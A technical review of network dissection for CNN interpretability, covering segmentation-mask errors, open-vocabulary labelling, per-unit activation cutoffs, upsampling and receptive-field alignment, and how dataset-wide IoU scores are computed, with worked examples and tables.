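When a segmentation model supplies the concept masks, its mistakes affect the scores. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on Broden+, their model gave 77.09% of pixels the correct object class, but its average IoU across object classes was only 23.36%. Pixel accuracy mostly reflects common classes, while average IoU counts every class equally, so the model probably does much worse on rare objects. If its lamp masks had an IoU of 0.23 with the real lamps, a unit that matched the real lamps perfectly would also score 0.23, and a weaker lamp unit could fall below the cutoff. Errors could also raise a unit's score if the unit and the segmentation model make the same mistakes.

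Bau and colleagues checked one label against human annotations. Unit 150 had an IoU of 0.09 with the airplane masks from their segmentation model. They then tested the unit on ImageNet, where people had labelled the images "airliner", "warplane" or one of many other objects. A threshold on the unit's highest activation separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the airplane label is not just an error of the segmentation model. However, the test covers only one unit and a common object, so it provides little evidence about labels for rarer objects.

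### Masks for any list of words

An ordinary segmentation model has a fixed list of classes. Open-vocabulary models take the list as an input, so the user can ask for any word. They rely on networks trained to match images with text. La Rosa and Gilpin used these models to label units in three steps:

1. The user writes a list of concepts.
2. The model gives each pixel a score for every concept on the list and assigns the pixel to the concept with the highest score.
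3. The procedure turns the result into one mask per concept and compares the masks with the unit's activations as before.

They tested this on 50 units from a ResNet18 trained on Places365, using datasets that already had human labels. These included Pascal-Context, with 459 classes, and COCO-Stuff, which labels both objects and background such as sky in everyday photographs. The table gives the average IoU for human masks and for masks from two open-vocabulary models, CAT-Seg and MasQCLIP. Range 1 contains each unit's lowest activations and range 5 the highest, which are closest to those the original method uses.

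| Activation range | Pascal-Context: human | CAT-Seg | MasQCLIP | COCO-Stuff: human | CAT-Seg | MasQCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.179 | 0.152 | 0.164 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.117 | 0.101 | 0.104 | 0.111 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.086 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 0.112 | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 0.077 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

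In range 5 the averages differ by at most 0.002, far less than the standard deviation between units of about 0.05. CAT-Seg also stays close to the human masks in the other ranges, while MasQCLIP is often lower.

Units can receive different labels even when the averages are similar. La Rosa and Gilpin compared the labels on ADE20K. The explanations from human masks and model masks shared 91% of their concepts in range 2 but only 56% in range 5. Some differences were minor, such as "CD player" instead of "video player". Others were errors, since the model often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. Each method's IoU is measured against its own masks, so a unit could score highly for "arcade machine" by responding to tanks that the model mislabelled.

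The main advantage is for networks that no labelled dataset suits. For the bird classifier, La Rosa and Gilpin wrote lists of species, colours, shapes and body parts. The average IoU in range 5 was 0.077 with these lists, compared with 0.052 with human labels from ADE20K. Participants in a 100-person study rated the relevance of the new explanations at 4.30 out of 5 and that of the ADE20K explanations at 1.51.

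La Rosa and Gilpin describe several new sources of error. The model has to give every pixel a word from the list, so if the list has "dog" but not "horse", the model may put horses in the "dog" mask, and a unit that responds to horses could be labeled "dog". Adding "background" or "other" to the list helps only if the model learned to use such words in training. Words that overlap in meaning also cause errors. If the list has both "animal" and "cat", each pixel of a cat can get only one of those words, so La Rosa and Gilpin put general and specific words in separate lists.

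Adding a word can also change the masks of other words. Suppose a pixel scores 0.40 for "road" and 0.35 for "path". It belongs to "road" until the user adds "sidewalk", for which it scores 0.45. The procedure then has to regenerate all the masks for that list, and labels unrelated to sidewalks may change.

The vocabulary is still limited in practice. The model stores a score for every word at every pixel, so scoring 10,000 words on a 224 by 224 pixel image would take about 500 million numbers, or 2 GB at four bytes each. Many models also learn from fixed phrases such as "a photo of a [word]", which suit objects better than patterns. A user could add "corner of a room" to the list, but the model might not mark corners reliably.

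Adding words makes the scores harder to interpret. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing shop concepts, the unit that had matched "trade name" received a label that included them, and its IoU rose. They argue that this is safe because a new word replaces the old label only if it fits the activations better. However, as long as the other masks stay the same, adding words can never lower the best score, and a new word could get that score by chance. A researcher who looks at a unit's images, adds a word that seems to fit them and scores it on the same images will therefore tend to overestimate the match. Scoring the new label on other images would show how much of the improvement is real.

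## Choosing the activation cutoff for each unit

Activations can be numbers of any size, so network dissection needs a cutoff above which they count as "on" before it can compare a unit with a label mask. Bau and colleagues set the cutoff to keep the top 0.5% of each unit's activations. A lower cutoff can change a unit's label from an object, such as a horse, to a colour.

### A separate cutoff for each unit

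Bau and colleagues defined the activation threshold of unit k, written T_k, by the equation

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

where a_k is the activation of unit k at a random position in a random image. The probability covers every position of the unit's activation map in every image of the dataset. The share on the right-hand side is the activation quantile, τ. For example, each unit in AlexNet's conv5 layer has 13 × 13 = 169 activations per image. Over Broden's roughly 60,000 images, this makes about 10 million activations per unit, and T_k is the value that the largest 50,000 of them exceed.

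A single cutoff for all units would not work because their activations differ in scale. Suppose two units respond to lamps, but one has activations from 0 to 5 and the other from 0 to 50. With a shared cutoff of 10, the first unit would never be on, and the second would be on wherever the image looked slightly like a lamp.

These differences in scale need not mean anything. Many convolutional networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. In such a network, an engineer could multiply all the learned numbers in one unit's filter by 10 and divide the next layer's weights for that unit by 10 without changing the network's output. The unit's activations would be ten times larger, but so would T_k, so the activation mask would stay the same.

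A cutoff at a fixed fraction of each unit's maximum would also remove the effect of scale. The code that Bau and colleagues released includes a helper function for this, with half the maximum as its default. However, such a cutoff depends entirely on the unit's largest activation. If one unusual image raised that activation from 40 to 80, a cutoff at half the maximum would rise from 20 to 40. One extra activation among 10 million would hardly change T_k.

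### How the code estimates the cutoff

To find T_k exactly, a program would have to sort 10 million numbers for each of 256 units. The code instead reads the activations once, in batches, and keeps a small summary for each unit. It uses an algorithm that Zohar Karnin, Kevin Lang and Edo Liberty published in 2016, which works roughly like this:

1. Store a unit's activations in a buffer, which initially has room for 24,576 values.
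2. When the buffer is full, sort the values and discard every second one. Each remaining value now stands for two activations.
3. Continue reading, and thin the stored values again whenever space runs out. Values that survive a second thinning stand for four activations, then eight, and so on.
4. At the end, sort all the remaining values, add up how many activations each one stands for, and read off 1,000 values at evenly spaced ranks from the largest to the smallest.

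The code randomly chooses whether each thinning discards the odd or the even values, so the errors do not all push the estimate in the same direction. According to the code comments, the accuracy is better than 0.1%. If this means 0.1% of all positions, the true share above T_k could be as low as 0.4% or as high as 0.6%.

The masking step then multiplies τ by 1,000 and looks up the stored value at that place in the list. For τ = 0.005 this is place 5, counting the maximum as place 0. The 1,000 values have 999 gaps, so the share of activations above this value is 5/999, or 0.5005%. The list only allows steps of about 0.1 percentage points. For example, τ = 0.0025 falls between places 2 and 3, and the code rounds it to place 3, which gives about 0.3%.

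The masking step defaults to τ = 0.01, while the scripts for dissecting PyTorch networks set τ to 0.005. A researcher who runs the masking step on its own without changing τ will therefore count twice as many activations as the original method does.

### How often each unit is on

With τ = 0.005, a unit with a 13 by 13 map has 169 × 0.005 = 0.845 active positions per image on average. A 7 by 7 map, which is common in the last layers of newer networks, has 49 positions, so the average is 0.245. At least three quarters of the images must then have no active positions, because an average of 0.245 allows at most 24.5% of images to have one or more.

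The number of active positions per image varies widely around the average. If a conv5 unit responds to lamps and a typical lamp activates a 3 by 3 block of positions, its 50,000 active positions fall in about 5,600 images, or 9% of Broden, and the other 91% have none.

The 0.5% share applies only to the dataset as a whole. If a unit responds to stripes, and all its active positions are in texture photographs that make up 10% of the images, it is active at 5% of the positions in those photographs.

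The rule counts the same share of positions as on for every unit, regardless of how often the unit responds strongly. If an airplane unit responds strongly at only 5,000 of its 10 million positions, the rule still counts 50,000 as on, so at least 45,000 of them are weaker responses, perhaps to birds or patches of sky. If a sky unit responds strongly at 1 million positions, the rule counts only the strongest 50,000, so the activation mask covers a small part of the sky. This limits the IoU that a unit can reach with a concept that covers a large area.

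Choosing a cutoff for each unit prevents a unit from improving its score by being on everywhere. It also makes comparisons between networks fairer, since a network with larger activations does not get larger masks.

The equation may have no solution for units that are almost always zero. Suppose an airplane unit in a ReLU layer is positive at 5,000 positions and exactly zero at the other 9,995,000. Then 0.05% of its activations are above zero and 100% are above any negative number, so no value of T_k satisfies the equation. The code would estimate T_k as zero, and the mask would then depend on how the method treats activations equal to the cutoff. Bau and colleagues wrote that the mask includes values greater than or equal to T_k, which would turn on every position in every image. Their code includes only values greater than T_k, so it would keep just the positive responses, which is more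 sensible.

### Labels at tighter and looser cutoffs

Zhou and colleagues tested how the choice of τ affects labels by varying it from 0.0025 to 0.04 for conv5 of an AlexNet trained on scenes. With τ below 0.005, the method identified fewer objects. With larger values, it gave more units general labels, such as colours and textures, or labels for large regions.

They also followed two units in detail, one that responds to paintings and one that responds to horses. For each, they plotted the IoU of every concept that scored highest at some value of τ. At tight cutoffs the two units had different labels, but at loose ones the best match for both was the colour brown.

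An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. For simplicity, it uses positions on the original grid. Suppose horses cover 30,000 of a unit's 10 million positions and brown covers 1 million. As τ rises, the unit's mask covers nearly all the horses and then more and more of everything else.

| τ | Active positions | Of these, on horses | Of these, on brown | IoU with "horse" | IoU with "brown" |
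|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 25,000 | 12,000 | 12,500 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 0.005 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 200,000 | 26,000 | 90,000 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.04 | 400,000 | 28,000 | 160,000 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The unit responds in the same way at every cutoff, and the share of its active positions that are brown falls from 50% to 40%. "Brown" has the highest IoU at τ = 0.04 because a mask of 400,000 positions is much too big for "horse" and closer in size to "brown". In the first row, the very small mask covers less of the horses, so the IoU is lower than at 0.005. A unit that only just counted as a detector could lose its label this way, which fits the finding that the tightest cutoffs identify fewer objects.

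IoU favours concepts whose total area is similar to that of the activation mask, and τ sets the mask's area. The test is good evidence that labels depend on τ, but weaker evidence that 0.005 is the best value. It covers one layer of one network, and choosing the value that produces the most object labels assumes that units detect objects.

### What the top 0.5% leaves out

A later layer receives all of a unit's activations, including those below the cutoff. Suppose a unit has the value 10 at 0.5% of positions, 1 at 20% of positions and 0 elsewhere. If the later layer averages the unit over all positions, it gets 0.005 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.25. The weak responses supply 0.2 of this, or 80%, but network dissection leaves them out.

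La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, argue that a high cutoff gives only a partial view of a unit and could make a layer look uninterpretable when its units respond to clear concepts at lower activations. They also report preliminary experiments in which a network used several activation ranges to make its decisions.

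Their method introduced the five activation ranges that La Rosa and Gilpin later used. It splits all of a unit's non-zero activations into five groups with K-Means, an algorithm that groups numbers so that each is closest to the average of its own group. The mask for each range includes only the pixels whose activation lies between that group's minimum and maximum. The method then finds the label that best matches each mask, joining up to three concepts with "and", "or" and "and not". The researchers chose five groups because using more mostly repeated the same labels and lowered the average scores.

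They ran most of their tests on the last layer of a ResNet18, with ADE20K as the probing dataset. They also ran the method on untrained networks, whose activations are essentially random, and every range received labels such as "black or blue or grey". They concluded that the method produces these default labels when a range has no particular meaning. The table gives the average IoU for each range, the share of the range's active pixels that lie inside its label, and the percentage of ranges with default labels in 128 randomly chosen units. The DenseNet161 is a deeper network whose tested layer has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative.

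| Activation range | Average IoU (ResNet18) | Active pixels inside the label (ResNet18) | Default labels (ResNet18) | Default labels (DenseNet161) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% | 5% |

The lowest range in the ResNet18 has the highest IoU, but 93% of its labels are defaults. Its masks are large, so they overlap well with large concepts such as colours. Researchers therefore can't use IoU scores to decide which range has the clearest meaning.

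The results for ranges 3 and 4 support the objection. Almost none of their labels are defaults, so these activations appear to carry information that the top 0.5% does not include. One unit responded to streets in every range, but in more specific contexts at higher activations. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so a single label would leave out at least two of these.

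In the DenseNet161 layer, default labels are mostly in the middle range, where activations are close to zero. Only 5% of the labels in the lowest range are defaults. The lowest activations are strongly negative and seem to correspond to specific concepts, but a cutoff that keeps only the highest activations cannot detect this correspondence.

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected the 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts across all five activation ranges. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas, who developed the method of combining concepts, had put the figure at 31% using only the highest activations. The gap is partly because a unit with five labels has more chances to include an unrelated one than a unit with a single label. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective.

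In 2025, La Rosa and Gilpin scored all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18. With ADE20K's human labels, the average IoU fell from 0.219 in the lowest activation range to 0.070 in the highest, and the share of active pixels inside the label fell from 35% to 18%. The pattern is the same as in 2023, but with somewhat lower scores in every range.

### The case for a tight cutoff

Zhou and colleagues defend the tight cutoff because it shows which fine-grained concepts a unit selects. Their main example is the painting and horse units. Both are sensitive to brown in general, and only their strongest activations show how they differ, so a loose cutoff would make them look the same.

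The results for separate ranges partly support this defence. In the ResNet18, lower activations tended to match general concepts such as "building" or "sky", and higher ones matched more specific objects. Lower activations often surrounded the object that higher ones covered. The lowest range also had mostly default labels, so adding it to the mask would probably have made the labels worse. The horse unit's "brown" label might itself be partly a default, since the method produces colour labels for random activations.

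However, the defence justifies a label for the unit's strongest activations but does not show that the weaker ones are unimportant. Even the strongest activations often fall outside the labelled concept. In tests by La Rosa and colleagues, an average of only 14% of the pixels in the top 0.5% were inside the single concept that network dissection chose. A label such as "horse" is therefore best understood as the concept that most closely matches a unit's strongest responses, not as a full description of when the unit is active.

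A moderately looser cutoff may do little harm. The highest of the five ranges is wider than the top 0.5%, but when both methods could combine three concepts, its labels had an average IoU of 0.09, compared with 0.08 for the top 0.5%. The share of active pixels inside the label was also higher, at 22% compared with 15%.

### Other ways to set the cutoff

The top 1% cutoff that Bau and colleagues used for VGG-16 in 2020 leaves an average of 1.96 active positions per image in that network's 14 by 14 maps, compared with 0.98 at the original setting. The original T_k selects the top share of positions on the small activation maps, while the 2020 cutoff selects the top share of pixels on the enlarged maps. Enlarging a map fills in values between the original positions, so the two cutoffs can differ slightly even for the same τ.

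The 2020 study also used the cutoff to control an image-generating network. To add doors to the network's pictures of churches, the researchers raised 20 door units to their cutoff values at a chosen place in the picture. The cutoff works well for this because it is a high value on each unit's own scale.

*GAN Dissection*, the earlier study of image generators, chose a separate cutoff for each pair of a unit and a concept instead of using a fixed share. It picked the cutoff that maximized the ratio of mutual information to joint entropy for the activation mask and the label mask. Mutual information is how much one mask reveals about the other, and joint entropy is the total uncertainty in both. The ratio is 1 if the masks are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

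For example, suppose lamps cover 10 of every 100 pixels. At a loose cutoff, a unit is on at 30 pixels, including all 10 lamp pixels, and the ratio is 0.17. At a tighter cutoff, it is on at 10 pixels, including 8 lamp pixels, and the ratio is 0.38. The method would choose the tighter cutoff, which in this case also raises the IoU from 10/30 to 8/12.

This approach suits concepts of very different sizes, because a unit can have a small mask for "lamp" and a large one for "sky". But units are no longer on equally often, and choosing the best cutoff for every unit-concept pair makes scores more likely to be high by chance. The researchers therefore chose the cutoffs on separate images. In 2020, Bau and colleagues returned to a fixed share, using the top 1% for both their image generator and VGG-16.

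Zhou and colleagues used another rule to explain individual predictions. To show which parts of a photograph led a classifier to answer "gardening", they marked the top 0.2 of a unit's activations within that image. If this means 20% of the positions, it is about 10 of the 49 in a 7 by 7 map. Every photograph then has a marked region, even if the unit barely responds to it. This works for showing where a unit contributes to a prediction, but would be a poor way to choose labels because weak responses would count as much as strong ones.

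### What to disclose

Reports of unit labels should give τ as a percentage of activations. La Rosa and colleagues, for example, describe the usual setting as activations "above the 0.005 percentile", which would literally include almost every activation, although their formula shows they mean the top 0.5%. Reports should also identify the images used to calculate the cutoffs, since a different probing dataset changes T_k even when τ is the same.

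Several smaller details can affect the masks:

- the layer, the size of its activation maps, and whether the activations come before or after ReLU
- whether the cutoff comes from the original maps or the enlarged ones
- whether the mask includes values equal to the cutoff, which matters for units that are nearly always zero
- whether the program sorted all the activations or estimated the cutoff, and how many quantiles it stored

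If the study uses a different cutoff for each concept or several ranges per unit, the report should describe how the researcher chose them and on which images. Giving the labels at a second value of τ would also help, because labels that stay the same at 0.5% and 1% are less likely to depend on the exact cutoff. The code saves the activations and the 1,000 quantiles to disk, so a researcher can repeat the masking step at 1% without rerunning the network.

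## Enlarging activation maps to the size of the label masks

A unit's activation map is much smaller than Broden's label masks. In AlexNet's conv5 layer, each map has 13 by 13 positions, while the masks for the same images have about 113 by 113. Bau and colleagues therefore enlarge each map to the size of the masks before comparing them.

Shrinking the masks to the size of the activation map would damage the labels of small objects. Each position of a 13 by 13 grid would represent about 75 mask positions, so a lamp that filled 20 of them would either disappear or fill the whole position. Enlarging the map leaves the labels intact but requires estimating how the unit responds between its measured positions.

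### Bilinear interpolation

The method fills in the missing values by bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four nearest measured values. Suppose these are a (top left), b (top right), c (bottom left) and d (bottom right). At a point a fraction x of the way from left to right and y of the way from top to bottom, the estimate is

(1 − x)(1 − y)a + x(1 − y)b + (1 − x)yc + xyd

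For example, neighbouring conv5 positions are 8 mask positions apart, so a pixel two mask positions to the right of a and four below it has x = 0.25 and y = 0.5. If a = 10, b = 2, c = 6 and d = 0, the estimate is 3.75 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 0 = 6.25, and the pixel would be on with a cutoff of 6.

An average can't exceed its largest input, so a pixel can be on only if at least one of the surrounding positions reaches the cutoff. The released code also has a bicubic function, which fits smooth curves and can overshoot the measured values, but the scoring step uses the bilinear function.

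### Where each value belongs in the image

Interpolation needs a location in the image for every measured value. Zhou and colleagues place each value at the centre of its receptive field. The code describes a layer's receptive fields with three numbers: the pixel where the first field starts (the offset), the width of a field, and the step from one field to the next. It calculates the centre of field i, counting from 0, as

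offset + half the width, rounded down + i × step

For conv5 the offset is −64, the width is 163 and the step is 16. The offset is negative because several layers add a border of zeros around their input, so the first field starts outside the image. The first centre is at pixel −64 + 81 = 17, the second at 33 and the last at 209. The code halves these positions to match the label masks, giving mask positions 8, 16 and so on up to 104. The code repeats the nearest edge value between the outermost centres and the border of the image.

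General-purpose functions for enlarging images don't account for receptive fields. The upsampling function in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has a setting called align_corners. When it is on, the corner values of the small map go to the corners of the large one, and when it is off, which is the default, bilinear enlargement puts each value at the centre of an equal share of the image. The table shows where each setting would put three of conv5's 13 columns on a mask with positions 0 to 112.

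| Convention | First column | Middle column | Last column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive-field centres | 8 | 56 | 104 |
| PyTorch default | 3.8 | 56 | 108.2 |
| Corners aligned | 0 | 56 | 112 |

The conventions agree in the middle of the image. At the edges, the PyTorch default differs from the receptive-field centres by about 4 mask positions (8 image pixels), and aligned corners differ by 8 mask positions (16 image pixels).

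### The order of operations

The original method calculates the cutoff from the small maps but applies it to the enlarged ones:

1. Find T_k from the unit's activations at all positions of its original maps.
2. Enlarge the activation map A_k(x) of each image x to a map S_k(x) with the resolution of the label masks.
3. Mark the pixels where S_k(x) reaches T_k. These form the activation mask M_k(x).

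BioExp, a separate toolkit with a dissection function, reverses the last two steps. It applies the cutoff to the small map, then enlarges the resulting grid of ones and zeros by copying the nearest value. Its masks therefore consist of rectangular blocks, and each position above the cutoff adds one full block, no matter how far above it is. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) also describes network dissection as applying the cutoff before interpolating the mask. This may only be a loose summary, but implementing it literally would produce different masks from the original code.

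### The area of a single peak

In the original order, the size of the mask depends on the strength of the response. The simplest case is an isolated peak, where one position has the value h and all its neighbours are zero. The area of its mask follows from the bilinear formula. This calculation is original to this report.

Let u and v be the horizontal and vertical distances from the peak, in grid cells, where a cell is the square between neighbouring positions. The enlarged map has the value h(1 − u)(1 − v) up to one cell away and zero beyond that. Writing t for T/h, the ratio of the cutoff to the peak, a pixel is on if (1 − u)(1 − v) is greater than t. In one quarter of the area around the peak, the part that satisfies this has the area

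∫ from t to 1 of (1 − t/w) dw = 1 − t + t ln t

where w stands for 1 − u. The four quarters together give

area = 4(1 − t + t ln t) grid cells

| Peak height | Area above the cutoff, in grid cells |
|---|---|
| 1.1 T | 0.02 |
| 1.5 T | 0.25 |
| 2 T | 0.61 |
| 2.6 T | 0.99 |
| 4 T | 1.61 |
| 10 T | 2.68 |

A peak must be about 2.6 times the cutoff to cover an area equal to one cell. A peak just above the cutoff covers almost no area, and even an extremely high one covers less than four cells.

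As a result, the activation mask may not cover 0.5% of the pixels, even though T_k selects 0.5% of the positions. A conv5 unit has 0.845 active positions per image on average, and a cell in the interior of the grid covers 64 of the mask's 12,769 pixels, or 0.5%. If every active position were an isolated interior peak of height 2T_k, which covers 0.61 of a cell, the mask would cover 0.845 × 0.61 × 0.5%, or about 0.26% of the pixels.

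Real responses often spread over several neighbouring positions and lose less area than an isolated peak. For a 3 by 3 block of positions with the value 2T, surrounded by zeros, the same calculation gives 8.6 cells instead of 9. At the border, the mask can grow because the code repeats the edge values. With conv5's anchors, an isolated peak of height 2T covers about 1.3 cells on an edge of the grid and about 2.2 cells in a corner, compared with 0.61 in the interior. How far the total departs from 0.5% thus depends on the shape, strength and location of a unit's responses. The 2020 study of VGG-16 avoided this problem by taking its cutoff from the enlarged maps.

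### Small objects on coarse grids

Interpolation makes a mask smoother but adds no information about where in a cell the unit detected something. This matters most for small objects. One cell of a 7 by 7 map covers 1/49 of the image, or about 2.04%. If an object covers 0.3% of the image and the mask is one cell, the IoU for that image is at most 0.3/2.04, or about 0.15, even when the object lies entirely inside the mask.

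| Map size | Average cell, as a share of the image | Highest IoU for an object covering 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 2.04% | 0.15 |
| 13 by 13 | 0.59% | 0.51 |
| 14 by 14 | 0.51% | 0.59 |

A ceiling of 0.15 is still above the 0.04 cutoff for a concept detector, but a unit can reach it only by finding every such object and responding to nothing else. If the unit found only a quarter of them and responded to nothing else, its IoU could be at most about 0.10.

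A stronger response can lower the IoU. On a 7 by 7 map, an isolated peak of 10T covers 2.68 cells, or 5.5% of the image, so its IoU with the same object is at most 0.055. A peak of only 1.5T covers about 0.5% of the image and could reach an IoU of 0.58 if it lay directly over the object.

### Shifted masks

Placing a value at the centre of its receptive field assumes that the unit responds to what is in the middle of the field, but nothing in training requires this. A filter can have its largest weights on one side, so a unit might respond most strongly when a dog's head is left of centre. Its masks would then lie to the right of the heads in every image.

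Receptive fields that extend beyond the image cause a similar problem. The first conv5 field runs from pixel −64 to pixel 98, so the method places its value at the center, pixel 17. The middle of the visible part, however, is pixel 49. The object that caused the response could easily be further into the image than the mask shows.

The PyTorch wrapper in Bau and colleagues' repository adds its own error. It divides the image width by the map width and uses the result as both field size and step, instead of calculating the exact receptive fields. This method is described as a heuristic in a code comment. One example script applies it to the last block of layers in a ResNet18, which has 7 by 7 maps for images 224 pixels wide. The heuristic puts the centres at pixels 16, 48 and so on up to 208, but the centres calculated from the network's standard layer settings are at 0, 32 and so on up to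 192. The wrapper therefore places every value 16 pixels too far to the right and 16 pixels too far down.

Such a shift can lower IoU even when a unit's mask has the right size and shape, for example when the mask is a square exactly the size of a square object but lies 16 pixels too far right and down.

| Width of the object | IoU after the shift |
|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 0.55 |
| 40 pixels | 0.22 |
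| 16 pixels | 0 |

Real masks rarely fit so well to begin with, so the relative loss will often be smaller. A researcher could test for a consistent shift by moving a unit's masks a few pixels in each direction and recalculating the IoU. If the score clearly rises when they are moved in one direction, the anchoring is probably wrong for that unit.

### Later PyTorch versions

Enlarging the maps for 256 units and about 60,000 images requires computing roughly 200 billion values per layer. According to CSAILVision, dissecting a ResNet18 takes about 20 minutes with the faster function in NetDissect Lite. The instructions do not include the function's name or an explanation of how it aligns the maps.

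Another PyTorch package for network dissection, with a copy hosted on Hugging Face, accepts an optional scale and offset for each layer and uses them when it draws a unit's masks. These settings probably describe where the map's positions lie in the image. If so, a user can still correct the alignment but has to supply the numbers. Anyone comparing scores from different versions should therefore check the enlargement function as well as τ and the dataset.

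### Comparing networks with different map sizes

Zhou and colleagues describe IoU as "comparable across networks" and use it to rank architectures, but the layers they compare have activation maps of different sizes. The code selects conv5 for AlexNet (13 by 13), conv5_3 for VGG-16 (14 by 14), inception_5b for GoogLeNet (7 by 7) and res5c for ResNet-152 (7 by 7). The highest possible IoU for small objects is therefore about a quarter as high for GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 as for VGG-16.

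This puts networks with coarse maps at a disadvantage. If a ResNet has more detectors than a VGG-16, its coarser maps can't explain the result and may make the gap look smaller than it is. If it has fewer detectors, or fewer for small things such as door handles, its coarser maps could be the reason. One way to test this would be to average VGG-16's maps down to 7 by 7 before enlarging them and count the detectors that remain.

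Comparisons within one layer don't have this problem. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation experiment on three ImageNet networks: a ResNet-50, a version of it without the ReLU function on the outputs of its residual blocks, and a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function there. Rotation reduced the share of interpretable units in the ordinary ResNet-50, left it about the same in the modified version, and raised it in the ConvNeXt. Rotating a layer doesn't change its map size, so the grid can't explain these differences. The results suggest that the advantage of single units over rotated directions, which Bau and colleagues found in AlexNet, depends on the activation function.

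### Units without a spatial map

The method applies only to convolutional units. A unit in a fully connected layer combines all positions of the previous layer into one number per image, and global pooling also reduces a channel's whole map to one number. The original code gives a globally pooled layer no field size, so it cannot calculate where that number belongs in the image.

Copying the single number to every pixel would make the activation mask cover either the whole image or none of it. If lamps fill 2% of each image that contains them, a unit that picked out exactly those images would have an IoU of only 0.02 with "lamp" and would not count as a detector. Only concepts that cover most of an image, such as scenes and textures, could score well.

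## Computing intersection over union across the dataset

Once enlarged, a unit's activation mask has the same resolution as the label masks, so their pixels line up. For each pair of unit and concept, network dissection counts the pixels in the intersection and union of the two masks in every image, sums each count over the dataset, and divides the total intersection by the total union to get one IoU. Images with large masks therefore affect the score most, and the relative sizes of the two masks limit how high it can be.

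### One division for the whole dataset

Bau and colleagues define the score of unit k for concept c as

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here M_k(x) is the unit's activation mask in image x, and L_c(x) is the concept's label mask in the same image. ∩ stands for the pixels in both masks, ∪ for the pixels in at least one, and the vertical bars for the number of pixels. Each Σ adds these counts over the images, so the method divides only once, after summing.

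The table shows how this works for a unit that responds to dogs, using four images with invented numbers.

| Image | Dog pixels | Active pixels | Shared pixels | Pixels in either mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a dog | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 5,200 | 0.35 |
| Dog in a street | 50 | 60 | 30 | 80 | 0.38 |
| Dog in a park | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Street without a dog | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
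| All four images | 5,150 | 2,080 | 1,830 | 5,400 | 0.34 |

The unit's dataset-wide score is 1,830/5,400, or 0.34, while the average of the four image scores is 0.18. The dataset-wide score is also an average of the image scores, but it weights each image by the number of pixels in either mask. The close-up has 5,200 of the 5,400 pixels, or 96% of the weight, so the unit's complete failure in the park hardly affects the result.

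A second unit might match both small dogs exactly and never respond to close-ups. Its IoU across the dataset would be 150/5,150, or 0.03, too low for it to count as a detector. The average of its per-image scores would be 0.67, excluding the street without a dog, where both masks are empty.

Empty masks are one reason to compute a single IoU over the whole dataset instead of averaging the IoUs of individual images. In most images, a given unit is inactive and a given concept is absent, so the image's IoU is 0/0 and an average would need a rule for such cases. Tiny errors can also lower an average sharply. Suppose a unit matches a concept exactly in 40 images, with 500 pixels in each, and has one stray active pixel in each of 960 other images. The dataset-wide IoU is 20,000/20,960, or 0.95, but the average over the 1,000 images is 0.04.

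The single division also has a drawback, because a score can depend mostly on a small share of a concept's images. An object in Broden appears in 491 images on average. If 50 of these were close-ups with 5,000 object pixels each and the other 441 had 100 each, the close-ups would contain 85% of the object's labeled pixels. The score would then mostly measure how the unit responds to close-ups.

### Leaving out images without the right kind of label

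The sums for each concept include only the Broden images that have at least one label from the concept's category. Bau and colleagues added this rule because the source datasets label different things, and an image without object labels can still contain objects.

Suppose a unit responds to lamps. In the images with object labels, lamps cover 200,000 pixels, and the unit is active on 100,000 pixels, 60,000 of which are on lamps. It is also active on 80,000 pixels in OpenSurfaces photographs, which have material labels but no object labels. If only the images with object labels are counted, the unit's IoU for "lamp" is 60,000/(100,000 + 200,000 − 60,000), or 0.25. If the OpenSurfaces photographs were included, the 80,000 pixels would count as errors even if all of them showed lamps, and the IoU would fall to 60,000/320,000, or 0.19.

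| Category of the concept | Images in the sums |
|---|---|
| Colour | all images |
| Object | ADE20K and Pascal photographs, about 29,800 |
| Part | ADE20K and Pascal photographs with a labelled part |
| Scene | ADE20K photographs with a scene label, about 17,800 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces photographs with a labelled material |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset, at most 6,600 |

As a side effect, a unit can respond to anything in the excluded images without lowering its score. If the 80,000 pixels in OpenSurfaces showed taps instead of lamps, the unit's IoU for "lamp" would still be 0.25.

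Counting only images labeled for a concept's category matters most for textures, because it excludes at least 89% of Broden's images from their scores. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000,000 pixels, 100,000 of them in texture photographs. "Striped" covers 1,750,000 pixels, and the unit is active on 80,000 of them. Its IoU is 80,000/(100,000 + 1,750,000 − 80,000), or 0.045, which is enough to count as a detector. If all its active pixels counted, the IoU would be 0.030, which is too low.

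The other 900,000 pixels might lie on striped shirts and zebra crossings. If so, "striped" is a good label and ignoring them is correct. If they lie on car wheels instead, the unit could score higher for "wheel" than for "striped", and "wheel" would replace the misleading label. But if they lie on something that Broden has no class for, the unit keeps the label "striped" even though it is misleading.

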